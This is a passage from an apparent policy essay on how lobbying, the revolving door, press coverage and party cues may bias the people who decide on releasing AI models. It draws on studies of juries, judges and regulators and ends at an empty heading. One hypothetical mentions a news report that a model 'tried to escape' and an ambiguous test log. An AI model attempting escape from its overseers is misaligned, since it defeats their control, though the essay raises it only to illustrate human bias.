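The result depended heavily on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had built by sharing stories about AI regulation with one another. The other 75 were Reuters articles from periods around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the collection and 3% of the Reuters articles. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively.

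Two people coded each of the 100 articles separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. Because the final count is a negotiated reading by people with a shared interest in the subject, it is a shaky measure of the tactics, though the method is a reasonable way to list them.

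The list of capture mechanisms is also broad. It includes breaking copyright law and hyping a product, though neither necessarily influences a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but a count of news stories can't support a claim that strong. Such a count also misses whatever the participants kept private.

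### Lobbying and election spending

The AI industry's political spending is easier to measure than its effects. AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The centre, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, published its count at the end of September. The total was only about 0.01% of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were each worth close to $1 trillion.

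The backers of the largest network, Leading the Future, include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that the industry's groups mainly wanted a single national framework to override state AI laws, and set out to defeat lawmakers who pushed for tougher rules.

Supporters of stricter rules also spend money, some of it from a developer. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that backs AI safeguards. Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic among its industry donors, while Stan notes that the company restricted its contribution to policy education. Both descriptions can be right, because Anthropic wants rules that it thinks would make AI safer and also has a commercial interest in them.

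A dispute in October 2026 showed why the second interest deserves attention. Safety advocates were able to object to a draft AI safety bill written by Anthropic because it leaked. They said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the bill.

Lobbying has grown alongside the election money. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. A lobbyist whose firm represents the chipmaker Nvidia told Bloomberg Government that AI had gone from never coming up to coming up every day. Nvidia had recently won permission to sell AI chips to China, and Congress had dropped provisions that would have limited such sales. Both outcomes are consistent with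 successful lobbying, but also with the government simply deciding that the sales were good policy.

Most of this money goes to legislators and to groups that try to elect them. Legislators are supposed to respond to voters, and paying for an advert that changes voters' minds does not improperly influence an overseer. The danger to overseers comes later, if a politician who owes a seat to one side pressures a testing agency about a particular model.

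### The withdrawn reporting rule

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report to it every quarter on their training activities, the security of their models and the results of their attempts to make the models misbehave (Federal Register, 2024). The reports would have made the government less dependent on what developers chose to publish. The department withdrew the proposal in December 2025.

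The Lever, an investigative news outlet, linked the withdrawal to political donations. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) gives the dates. All of these gifts went to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2024 | Commerce Department proposes the rule |
| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Sam Altman, gives $5 million |
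| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the executive order behind the rule |
| March 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz give $9 million |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk gives $5 million |
| September 2025 | Brockman and his wife give $25 million |
| December 2025 | Commerce Department withdraws the rule |

The withdrawal clearly favoured the industry, since it spared developers a recurring duty. The Lever describes a pressure campaign by AI companies, and *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* reports that Google and Meta had publicly called for replacing the executive order. This is fair evidence of what the industry wanted and of its efforts to get it.

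The case is weaker on the public interest. The Lever quoted officials' warnings about "dangerous accidents" that could cause injury or death, but in the proposal that passage concerns military equipment and other products that the defence industry might build with AI. The rule's safety purpose was therefore narrower than the quotation suggests. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to collect such information but doesn't require it to, so withdrawing the rule did not violate any instruction from Congress. There were also objections on the merits. For example, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) criticised the use of computing power to decide which models the rule covered.

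The evidence that the money caused the rule's withdrawal is weaker still. In July 2024, before the Commerce Department had proposed the rule, the Republican platform promised to revoke the order behind it, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. At least $39 million of the $44 million in the table arrived after the revocation. The department could have kept the rule under the Defense Production Act alone, so the December withdrawal was still a choice, but there is little reason to think it would have chosen differently without Brockman's gift.

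Earlier donations could have mattered more. Birhane and colleagues note that Musk gave about $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. But he also publicly supported a strict Californian AI safety bill that year, which makes it hard to treat the donation as payment for deregulation. The Lever's account establishes a motive and a convenient result, but it does not establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

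A second episode comes closer to regulatory capture. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order for the government to review powerful models before release. Sacks, who had left the White House in March, telephoned to object, and so did Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The calls came just before Trump decided not to sign, and Musk and Zuckerberg ran companies that build such models.

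The people who called the president may still have been right about the order. Lawfare pointed out that a 90-day review would delay the companies that took part, and that officials could use early access to favour some firms over others. If those arguments changed the president's mind, that was persuasion rather than capture, but the calls were private, so outsiders cannot tell whether that is what happened.

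Carpenter and Moss also require a repeated pattern, and one may be forming. According to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), by September 2026 the federal government was considering two designs for an AI regulator, both run by the industry. Zuckerberg had reportedly also called Trump about that plan. In Laffont and Tirole's model, such a body would have a very high k, because the industry could reward its officials through their ordinary pay.

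The industry has not always got the policies it wanted, however. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June, executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were complaining that the improvised controls that followed were worse than anything Biden had proposed.

### Rules on jobs and conflicts of interest

A future job is probably the most valuable favour a developer can legally offer an official, so restricting such jobs should lower k. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) tested whether the prospect of a job changes the decisions of American patent examiners. Examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. The extra patents appeared to be of lower quality.

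The prospect of a private-sector job can also make officials stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Lawyers who later joined private firms that defend companies had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. The study found some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

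The difference may come from what the future employer wants. A law firm wants a skilled opponent, while a company with pending patent applications wants a lenient examiner. An AI developer might want either skill or leniency from a government tester, because it needs people who can find dangerous flaws but would also benefit from a favourable report while the tester still works for the government.

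A cooling-off period makes an official wait before taking certain jobs or contacting former colleagues. The main American federal law restricts contact more than employment. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled, and senior officials must wait a year before lobbying their old agency on anything, but they can usually take a job with the company at once. A developer could therefore still offer an AI tester a job, the largest favour available, because the work would be mostly technical and would require little contact with the government.

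A stricter rule would have drawbacks. Paul Christiano led AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, before joining OpenAI's board, and nothing suggests that he treated OpenAI leniently while in government. A long ban on such moves might have kept an unusually well-qualified person off the board or out of the government job. A more targeted rule would bar officials from working for any developer whose model they had tested in, say, the previous two years, and entitle them to part of their salary while the ban lasted.

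The evidence is better on conflicts of interest among the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 advisory meetings from 2001 to 2004 in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006). At 73% of them, at least one adviser or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Lurie and colleagues found only a weak link between conflicts and votes, and removing the conflicted advisers would not have reversed the result of any meeting.

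Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) covers nearly 1,400 advisers between 1997 and 2011. Advisers with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had odds of voting for it about one and a half times those of advisers with no ties. The odds were about five times as high for advisers who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

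These are correlations, and a company may recruit advisers who already like its products. Even so, the correlations suggest that ties to one company are more worrying than ties to several. An outside AI evaluator who consults for a single developer should not help judge that developer's model, while one who consults for several is a smaller risk. An evaluator who owns shares in a competitor should not help judge the model either, because they have a reason to want it held back.

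The reassuring result from 2006 may not apply to AI companies. An FDA committee often has a dozen or so voters, so a few biased ones seldom change the majority. They could change it much more easily on a board committee of four or five people.

### Expertise, funding and someone to argue back

Rules about money do little to prevent informational capture. To resist it, an agency needs staff who can test a model themselves and notice what a developer has left out. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society for this reason. Having enough staff matters as much as their skill. Lawfare questioned whether CAISI, as the federal testing centre was then called, could handle the proposed 90-day reviews, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Six overlapping reviews would push a small staff to rely on the developers' own tests.

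The stricter the cooling-off rules, the harder it is to hire the people best able to test a frontier model, because they often come from developers and expect to return to them. Higher pay would ease this. As the worked example showed, it will not beat a developer's offer, but it can make the job attractive to people who would refuse favours anyway.

Independent funding prevents regulated companies from rewarding or punishing the agency through its budget. A mandatory fee on every developer is safer than voluntary payments, but conditions attached to the money can still influence decisions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to speed up its reviews, and the agency has accepted deadlines in return. Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA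 staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines caused harm without anyone having to favour a particular company. A fee for testing AI models should therefore not come with a promise to finish by the developer's launch date.

A public advocate is an official whose job is to argue for people who would otherwise be unrepresented. Many American states have one for electricity customers, each of whom has only a small stake in the outcome, the problem Engstrom describes. *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014), by Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller, compared decisions on electricity prices and found that regulators allowed utilities lower returns where an advocate existed. States that create advocates may differ in other ways, such as having angrier customers, which could explain some of the gap.

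In a release decision, an advocate could question the developer's evidence and put objections on the record before the deciders vote. The advocate would need access to the same test results as the deciders, or they would depend on the developer for facts. Their remit would also need to cover both dangerous releases, which can harm people outside the company, and needless delays, which can harm patients waiting for a treatment that the model might help to find. An advocate who always argued for delay would add to the pressure on the overseer.

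## What publicity does to decision-makers

Overseers who are well paid and have no job offers or ties to any developer still see news coverage of AI models. This coverage varies in accuracy and tone, and some of it comes from people who want a particular decision. The best evidence on how it affects judgement comes from research on pretrial publicity, which is media coverage of a case that jurors or judges may see before the trial.

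### How researchers measure it

In a typical experiment, some volunteers read news articles about a defendant and others read unrelated stories. About a week later they all watch the same recorded trial and vote, so a large gap between the groups' verdicts probably comes from the articles.

In *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*, Ruva and Guenther (2017) showed 648 student jurors the trial of a woman accused of murdering her husband. Before discussing the case, 68% of those who had read articles hostile to the woman voted guilty, while 74% of those who had read articles hostile to the husband voted not guilty. One set of articles favored conviction and the other acquittal, so the difference between these groups is larger than the difference between jurors who have read hostile coverage and jurors who have read none.

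Reviews that pool many studies agree that publicity shifts judgments of guilt in the direction of the coverage. The Jury Expert (2014), citing a 1999 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues, reports that jurors who see negative coverage are more likely to find the defendant guilty than jurors who see milder coverage or none. A Purdue master's thesis, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, pooled 98 effects and found that favourable coverage makes the defendant seem less guilty.

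The size of the effect in the Purdue analysis depended on the type of crime, the medium, whether the case was real, and how long after the coverage people gave their verdict. It also depended on what the control group read and on whether researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries. Published and unpublished studies found effects of different sizes, so a review of published work alone would produce a different estimate.

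### Outside the laboratory

Jon Bruschke, who studies communication, thinks the experiments exaggerate the effect of publicity. In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, he points out that real trials often begin six months to two years after the arraignment, while the delay in experiments is usually a few weeks. People forget a lot during the longer wait. In one study, respondents read three front-page stories that named a drug dealer and murderer 17 times, and two weeks later only one person could recall the name.

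Evidence from real trials gives Bruschke some support. Bruschke and Loges (1999), in *Relationship between pretrial publicity and trial outcomes*, studied federal murder trials over three years. Courts convicted heavily publicised defendants at the same rate as defendants with no publicity, and convicted those with a little publicity most often. Convicted defendants with more publicity tended to receive longer sentences. Bruschke, Gonis and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of heterogeneous exposure and pre-deliberation queries on pretrial publicity effects*, report that roughly equal numbers of earlier studies had found an effect, no effect and mixed results.

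A juror who forgets a name can still keep the impression, so the forgotten name is weaker evidence than it seems. Trial records also can't show what the same jury would have done without the coverage. Bruschke acknowledges that a famous defendant may get better lawyers, and a judge may also screen the jurors more carefully. These advantages could cancel out a real effect of publicity and leave conviction rates equal. Counting studies is also crude, because a small study that missed an effect counts as much as a large one that found it.

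*Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014) addressed the criticism that laboratory studies of publicity are artificial. It used shadow jurors, who judge a real trial but have no say in its outcome. Of the participants, 115 lived where the case happened and had come across the coverage naturally, and another 156 got it from the researchers. Both groups tended to side with the party the coverage had favoured, with no significant difference between them, and the bias lasted through the trial. This is a good answer to the criticism, but the shadow jurors' decisions had no consequences, and with samples of this size the study could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

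The best evidence from real juries comes from France. Philippe and Ouss (2017), in *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection*, compared 16,342 criminal cases from 2004 to 2010 with the television news from the evening before each verdict. French courts set trial dates months ahead, so whether a verdict followed a crime story was close to random. The stories were about unrelated crimes.

French juries gave sentences that were 86 days longer on average when the news on the day before the verdict had included a crime. They usually sentence in whole years, so this is roughly equivalent to one defendant in four getting an extra year. Each story about a miscarriage of justice shortened sentences by about 40 days, but nearly all of these stories concerned a single scandal.

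The news did not change convictions. Only about 7% of defendants in these courts go free, because an investigating judge has already dropped the weak cases, so the news had little room to affect the verdict. In Bruschke's American data, publicity also affected the length of the sentence more than the verdict.

The French effect is also small, at 2.4% of the average sentence. Philippe and Ouss contrast it with laboratory studies in which an arbitrary number or emotional television excerpts raised sentences by 20% to 33%. The comparison is loose, since a story about the defendant should matter more than a story about a stranger. Still, publicity probably affects real decisions less than the experiments suggest, and it may affect decisions of degree more than yes-or-no decisions. After a week of bad press, an AI board that would release a model anyway might delay the release by a month or start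 with fewer users.

### How a news story changes the reading of evidence

News coverage seems to have much of its effect on jurors before they hear the evidence. According to the "story model" of jury decisions, jurors combine what they hear in court with what they already know into a single story, and then interpret later evidence to fit it. They can use the coverage to fill gaps left by the trial. In a related theory, predecisional distortion, once people lean towards one side, they read each new piece of evidence as more helpful to that side than it is.

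Ruva and Guenther found that the articles changed how jurors interpreted the trial evidence and how much they believed the defendant, and that these changes helped to explain the difference in guilt ratings. Emotion may also play a part. In *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough measured jurors' feelings before and after they read the articles, and again after the trial. Both hostile and favourable coverage affected anger and positive emotions.

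People also misremember where they learned something. Jurors who had read articles hostile to the defendant were more likely to attribute facts from the articles to the trial. Poor memory in general did not cause these errors. Before deliberating, jurors who had read about the case remembered parts of the trial better than the control group, probably because they had seen the basic facts several times.

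Suppose a director of an AI company reads in the newspaper that a model "tried to escape", then opens a test report containing an ambiguous log entry. The director will be inclined to read the entry as a second escape attempt, and a month later may remember the whole episode as something the testers found. A colleague who has just read that the model discovered a promising cancer drug may see the same entry as a harmless glitch. Both read the report, and both would probably say sincerely that they based their view on it.

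### Deliberation can spread the bias

Courts often assume that jurors who have not seen the coverage will correct those who have. To test this, Ruva and Guenther put their volunteers on juries of four to six people. On some juries everyone had read the same kind of article, and on others about half had read something different.

When half the jurors had read articles hostile to the defendant and half had read nothing relevant, the jury's view of her guilt was close to that of juries whose members had all read the hostile articles. The uninformed jurors had moved towards the biased ones. Diaz Ortega, Ruva and colleagues (2019), in *Jury Decision Making*, separately analysed 30 mock-jury deliberations and found that publicity influenced whether jurors discussed the trial evidence as favouring the prosecution or the defence. This suggests that bias can spread through seemingly ordinary argument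 about the evidence, even if nobody mentions a news story.

Mixing jurors with different biases helped in some cases. Among jurors who had read articles hostile to the dead husband, 84% favoured acquittal after deliberating with others who had read the same articles, compared with 64% of those who deliberated on mixed juries. Discussion on the mixed juries changed these jurors' votes but did not correct how they interpreted the evidence.

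A second experiment, Ruva and Coy's *Your bias is rubbing off on me* (2020), complicates this. It had 495 students on 96 juries consider the trial of a babysitter accused of killing an infant. Hostile coverage of the babysitter lost its effect during deliberation, and jurors who had read it ended up voting much like those who had read nothing. The influence of coverage that cast suspicion on the infant's parents did spread to other jurors. Every jury whose members had all read that coverage acquitted, according to the University of South Florida, while juries that had read only hostile coverage of the babysitter convicted 38% of the time.

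Ruva and Coy think the fading happens because discussion reminds jurors that they must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. The articles about the parents may have been powerful because they supplied another culprit. If Ruva and Coy are right, discussion tends to move a group towards the default its rules set for doubtful cases. An AI panel told to hold a model back unless the evidence shows it is safe might become more cautious as it talks, while a panel told to release the model unless someone proves it is dangerous might become less cautious.

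Both experiments used students, and the second gave them a 21-minute trial and 25 minutes to deliberate. Their results also differ on which kind of coverage spreads. Still, there is a hint of the same effect in the French data. Going by national viewing figures, only about two of the nine jurors in a typical case would have watched the main evening news on the night before the verdict. Some of the others may have come across the story elsewhere, but a few jurors who had seen the news may have been enough to shift a sentence that needed a majority.

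### Whether professionals resist

AI overseers are usually specialists, so the studies of judges are more relevant to them than the studies of students. In France, three professional judges deliberate and vote with the jurors, and the judges' presence did not prevent the effect.

However, Philippe and Ouss found no effect of crime news on sentences when professionals sat without jurors. For serious offences just below the level that requires a jury, the estimated change was less than 0.4% of the average sentence. Cases involving teenagers allow a closer comparison, because a French defendant who was under 16 at the time of the crime is tried by a judge and two appointed assessors, while one who was 16 or 17 is tried by a jury. Crime news lengthened the sentences given by juries but not those given by a judge and assessors.

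The difference between the two youth courts was statistically significant across the whole group, but not when Philippe and Ouss looked only at prison terms for 15- and 16-year-olds, who are the most alike. A court with three members is also less likely than one with twelve to include someone who watched the news, and judges may watch less news. Experience is a plausible explanation for the result, but not the only one.

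American judges did much worse when the information concerned the case in front of them. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave written cases to 265 judges at training conferences (*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, 2005). Some judges saw an extra fact that they had to disregard by law. In cases where they first had to rule on whether to admit that fact, the last column below covers only the judges who excluded it.

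| What the judges had to ignore | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| A settlement demand of $175,000 | Average award $1.4 million | $612,000 |
| A settlement demand of $10 million | Average award $808,000 | $2.2 million |
| A claimant's damaging admission to a lawyer | 56% ruled for the claimant | 29% |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49% convicted | 20% |
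| An injured man's old fraud conviction | Average award $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a drug offender revealed under a promise of protection | 78 months in prison | 86 months |
| Drugs and a gun that a car search turned up | 24% found grounds for the search | 28% |
| A confession police took after refusing the suspect a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

The differences in the first six rows were clear, except for the fraud conviction, where the result was borderline. In the sixth case, thirteen of the judges who saw the protected facts, a majority, refused the prosecutor's request to count them, but seven of the thirteen still gave more than the minimum sentence. Every judge in the comparison group whose answer counted gave the minimum.

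The judges seem to have managed it in the last two rows. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the prospect of an appeal may have helped, since higher courts often review rulings on searches and criminal convictions but rarely change an award for pain and suffering. For the car search, the judges may also have used a rule of thumb, such as distrusting an officer who claims to have smelled drugs. These explanations came after the results, and the study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the search case, so it could have missed a modest effect.

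The cases were also hypothetical, and judges might treat those less carefully than real ones. But the only earlier experiment on judges, by Landsman and Rakos, had similarly found that an excluded fact influenced them about as much as it influenced members of the public.

The French and American results are consistent if professionals are good at setting aside unrelated news but bad at setting aside facts about the case. An experienced AI evaluator may be able to ignore a frightening story about an unrelated robot, but will find it much harder to ignore a leaked message in which an engineer calls the model under review dangerous.

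Press coverage of decision-makers themselves can also affect their decisions. Philippe and Ouss cite a study by Lim and colleagues of American judges who stand in nonpartisan elections, which found that a substantial increase in press coverage of the courts (one standard deviation) lengthened the judges' sentences for serious violent crimes by nearly six months on average. The directors of an AI company don't face voters as those judges did, but they have shareholders, employees and their own reputations to consider, and a story that names them can put pressure on them without changing what they believe about the model.

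### Remedies that courts have tried

The easiest remedy is to tell people to disregard what they have heard. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* points out that appeal courts keep accepting such instructions as sufficient, despite research to the contrary. A review quoted by Stetson University (2025) found that excluded evidence still had a small but robust influence on verdicts after the judge's warning. Some jurors resent being told what not to think about, and others do not understand the instruction.

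How a judge words an instruction to ignore evidence makes some difference. When the excluded evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason, or said only that the evidence was obtained illegally. A leak gives an AI panel no reason to think a test score is false, so a chair who wants the panel to ignore the score should explain what is wrong with it, for instance that the model had seen the questions in training.

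Asking people whether they can be impartial is not much better. *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024) reports that many jurors believe they can ignore what they have read, and many judges believe they can restore those jurors' impartiality, but both are usually wrong. Temple Law School's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019) makes the same point about judges who ask jurors to put coverage out of their minds. Several judges in the American experiment were more realistic and wrote that they would withdraw from the case with the damaging admission, and one drew an extra answer box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it.

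Training has not helped so far. A federal court in Washington State made a video to teach jurors about unconscious bias, and *Trial by Tabloid* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 330 students. Students who had read publicity about a murder case were more likely to convict about nine days later, and the video made no difference. It dealt with bias in general, so a video about news coverage might do better. But *White Participants' Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts* notes that few studies have measured behaviour after teaching of this kind, and those that have rarely find an improvement. Philippe and Ouss add that warning jurors about crime news could backfire by drawing their attention to it.

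Delaying a decision probably reduces the influence of some kinds of coverage. In France, news affected only verdicts given the next day, with no detectable effect two days later. A board due to vote the morning after an alarming story about another company's model could wait until later in the week with little downside. Coverage of the case itself has a longer effect. It still influenced mock jurors after a week in Ruva's experiments and after nine days in the test of the video. Kerr (1994), in *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors*, concluded that research gave little support to postponing trials, and also doubted the value of questioning jurors, instructing them or relying on them to police one another.

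Ruva and Coy are more hopeful about choosing jurors who have seen less publicity, either by questioning candidates or by moving the trial to another area. They think remedies that reduce exposure have the most potential, although questioning depends on people recognising their own bias. Keeping jurors away from the news during the trial is also meant to reduce exposure.

### An AI board or panel

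Of the remedies courts use against publicity, screening works least well for AI safety decisions. A court can replace a biased juror with one of thousands of people who have never heard of the defendant. But almost everyone qualified to judge a frontier model will have read about earlier incidents, and many will have published opinions on them. Paul Christiano, for example, had published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe before he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

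American law's distinction between judging a case and writing a rule also applies to bias. A judge should withdraw if they reasonably appear biased, while someone challenging a rule-maker has to show that the rule-maker has what courts call an "unalterably closed mind". Applying the standard for judges to general views about AI risk would disqualify everyone on an AI panel, but it could sensibly apply to a member who has already said publicly that a particular model must or must not be released.

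AI overseers are experts, but their expertise may protect them from publicity less than a judge's does. A French judge has sentenced many people and has a settled sense of what a robbery deserves. An AI director may have taken part in only a handful of release decisions, each about a model unlike the last, and so may be closer to a juror. Knowing how neural networks work doesn't give the director practice at weighing disputed evidence.

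The composition of the panel is easier to control. A panel whose members all follow the same commentators, or belong to the same political side, resembles the juries on which everyone had read the same articles. Appointing some people who worry about dangerous releases and others who worry about needless delay should make someone more likely to challenge a slanted reading of the test results. The evidence comes from a few student experiments, so it supports choosing a mixed panel but doesn't guarantee that one will be fair.

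Members could also write down what they think the test results show before they discuss them. This would not remove anyone's bias, but it would record what members who had not seen the coverage thought before their colleagues could influence them. If the whole panel moved towards the view of the one member who had read a damaging article, the members could see the shift and ask why.

AI overseers also differ from jurors in that they should consider press coverage, which jurors must ignore, because they may learn something true and important from it. For example, an OpenAI director who refused to think about press reports of the suspected cryptocurrency hack would have been doing the job badly.

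The panel should turn the story into evidence that people can check. A member who reads a relevant claim would enter it in the panel's record with its source. Staff or an outside evaluator would then ask the developer for the logs and report before the vote whether they support the claim. This also helps with misattributed memories, since members can see in the record which facts came from a newspaper and which came from a test. A claim that nobody can check in time should stay in the record as unconfirmed. The same procedure should apply to favorable stories, such as a report that the model has found a new drug.

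Numbers need separate treatment because they strongly influenced the American judges. A settlement demand tripled or halved awards even though the judges knew the rule against using it. An AI panel hears such figures all the time, such as an investor's estimate of what a delay costs or a campaigner's probability of disaster. Wistrich and colleagues recommend giving judges a schedule of typical awards, so that they start from a considered figure instead of the last one they heard. A panel could start from its own record of the risk estimated for each earlier model before release and the incidents that followed.

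Another recommendation is to divide the work so that the judge who hears the settlement talks does not decide the case. At an AI company, the director who deals with journalists and negotiates launch dates with investors could take no part in the finding on risk. On a small board this leaves one fewer vote on the finding, but that director can still take part in the commercial decision afterwards.

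If Wistrich and colleagues are right that judges did better where an appeal was likely, most decisions about AI models lack a useful safeguard, because a second body is unlikely to review them. No second body had to approve OpenAI's October restart, for example. A reviewer with access to the panel's record could ask where each important fact came from, and send the decision back if one came from a headline.

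## Party cues and tailored persuasion

A party label can change how people read the evidence about an AI model, even though the label contains no information about the model. Partisan framing means presenting a question so that the answer signals loyalty to a political side. For example, whether a model has crossed a company's cybersecurity threshold is a question about test results. But if campaigners persuade people that doomsayers say "yes" and patriots say "no", a director also has to worry about which group their answer puts them in.

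Panel members can honestly disagree along political lines, for example about how much risk their threshold should allow. To tell a difference in values from an effect of framing, researchers keep the facts the same and change only the party label. Someone who objects to a policy because of what it does should object just as strongly when the other party proposes it.

### Judging a policy by its supporters

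In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave liberal and conservative students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare programme. In one version, the programme paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, plus food stamps, full medical insurance and college tuition. In the other, it paid $250 a month for at most 18 months, with few extras. Some students read that 95% of Democrats but only 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the programme. Others read the reverse. The students rated the programme from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

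| Programme and its supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Strict, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Strict, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

In one experiment, liberal students preferred a harsh welfare programme that Democrats supported to a generous one that Republicans supported, while conservative students preferred a generous programme backed by Republicans to a harsh one backed by Democrats. The students had read the report carefully and remembered its details. In a second experiment, liberals who saw no party positions rated the generous programme higher than the harsh one, at 4.75 to 3.31. Participants who knew more about welfare followed their party as much as those who knew little.

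The students did not notice this. They said that the details of the programme and their own philosophy of government had influenced them most, and that the views of Democrats and Republicans had influenced them much less. But they expected party positions to sway other people, particularly their opponents. A director's sincere statement that politics played no part in a decision is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

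The party label also changed what people thought the policy was. In Cohen's last experiment, 49 liberal students read about a job-training programme and wrote an editorial about it, which they believed would go to policymakers. Among those who saw no party positions, 76% wrote in favour, while 71% of those who read that Democrats opposed the programme wrote against it. The second group was also more likely to describe the jobs as menial or badly paid. An AI panel member could similarly see a proposed restriction as a real safeguard or as red tape, depending on who had asked for it.

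Cohen's samples were small (72 students in the first experiment) and made up of people with strong party loyalties. Policy content usually matters more than it did in those experiments. In a 2009 experiment by Adam Berinsky with about 4,000 American adults, support for a military intervention rose by 12% to 22% when both parties backed it instead of opposing it. Changing the reasons for the intervention and the likely casualties moved support by 5% to 12%.

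NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague in which people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference, which suggests that a chair may not reduce members' reliance on party cues by asking them to concentrate.

### Skill with numbers

Much of the evidence about an AI model is numerical, so it would help if people who are good with numbers were also less partisan. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested whether they are in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a study of about 1,100 people. Each person had to say what a small table of results showed. Some were told the table was about a skin cream and rashes, while others were told the same numbers were about crime and a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

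*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* shows how easily such data can be misread. In its example, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The large number 223 makes gun control look harmful. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better.

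In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people got the answer wrong. People with better number skills did better on the skin cream question, whatever their politics. On the gun question, those skills helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's party. Among people who had answered three of nine questions correctly on a test of number skills, partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their party than when it didn't. Among people who had answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues thought that skilled people accepted a quick answer if they liked it, and did the harder calculation only if they didn't.

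Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large representative sample of Americans. People were still more accurate when the answer suited their politics, but number skills helped them equally whether it did or not. Most other replications have had the same result, according to Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*. These findings weaken the concern that a panel of better mathematicians might be more divided.

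The partisan gap is fairly well established, at least for some subjects, but it is doubtful that skill widens it. Some political subjects produce no gap. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read data about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and a disputed drug about equally well.

Gustafsson and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce the bias. They showed British participants data on whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism, then showed them the same data again with help interpreting it. In the first experiment, a paragraph worked through the calculation and gave the percentages. This reduced the bias only slightly, perhaps because many people skipped the paragraph. In the second experiment, the table itself included the percentages, and the bias fell substantially.

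Test reports for an AI panel should print the percentage of attacks that got through next to the counts, which is easy to do. A safeguard that stopped 900 of 1,000 attacks let through 10%, and one that stopped 95 of 100 let through 5%, but the first sounds better when the report gives only the counts.

### Judges, lawyers and the public

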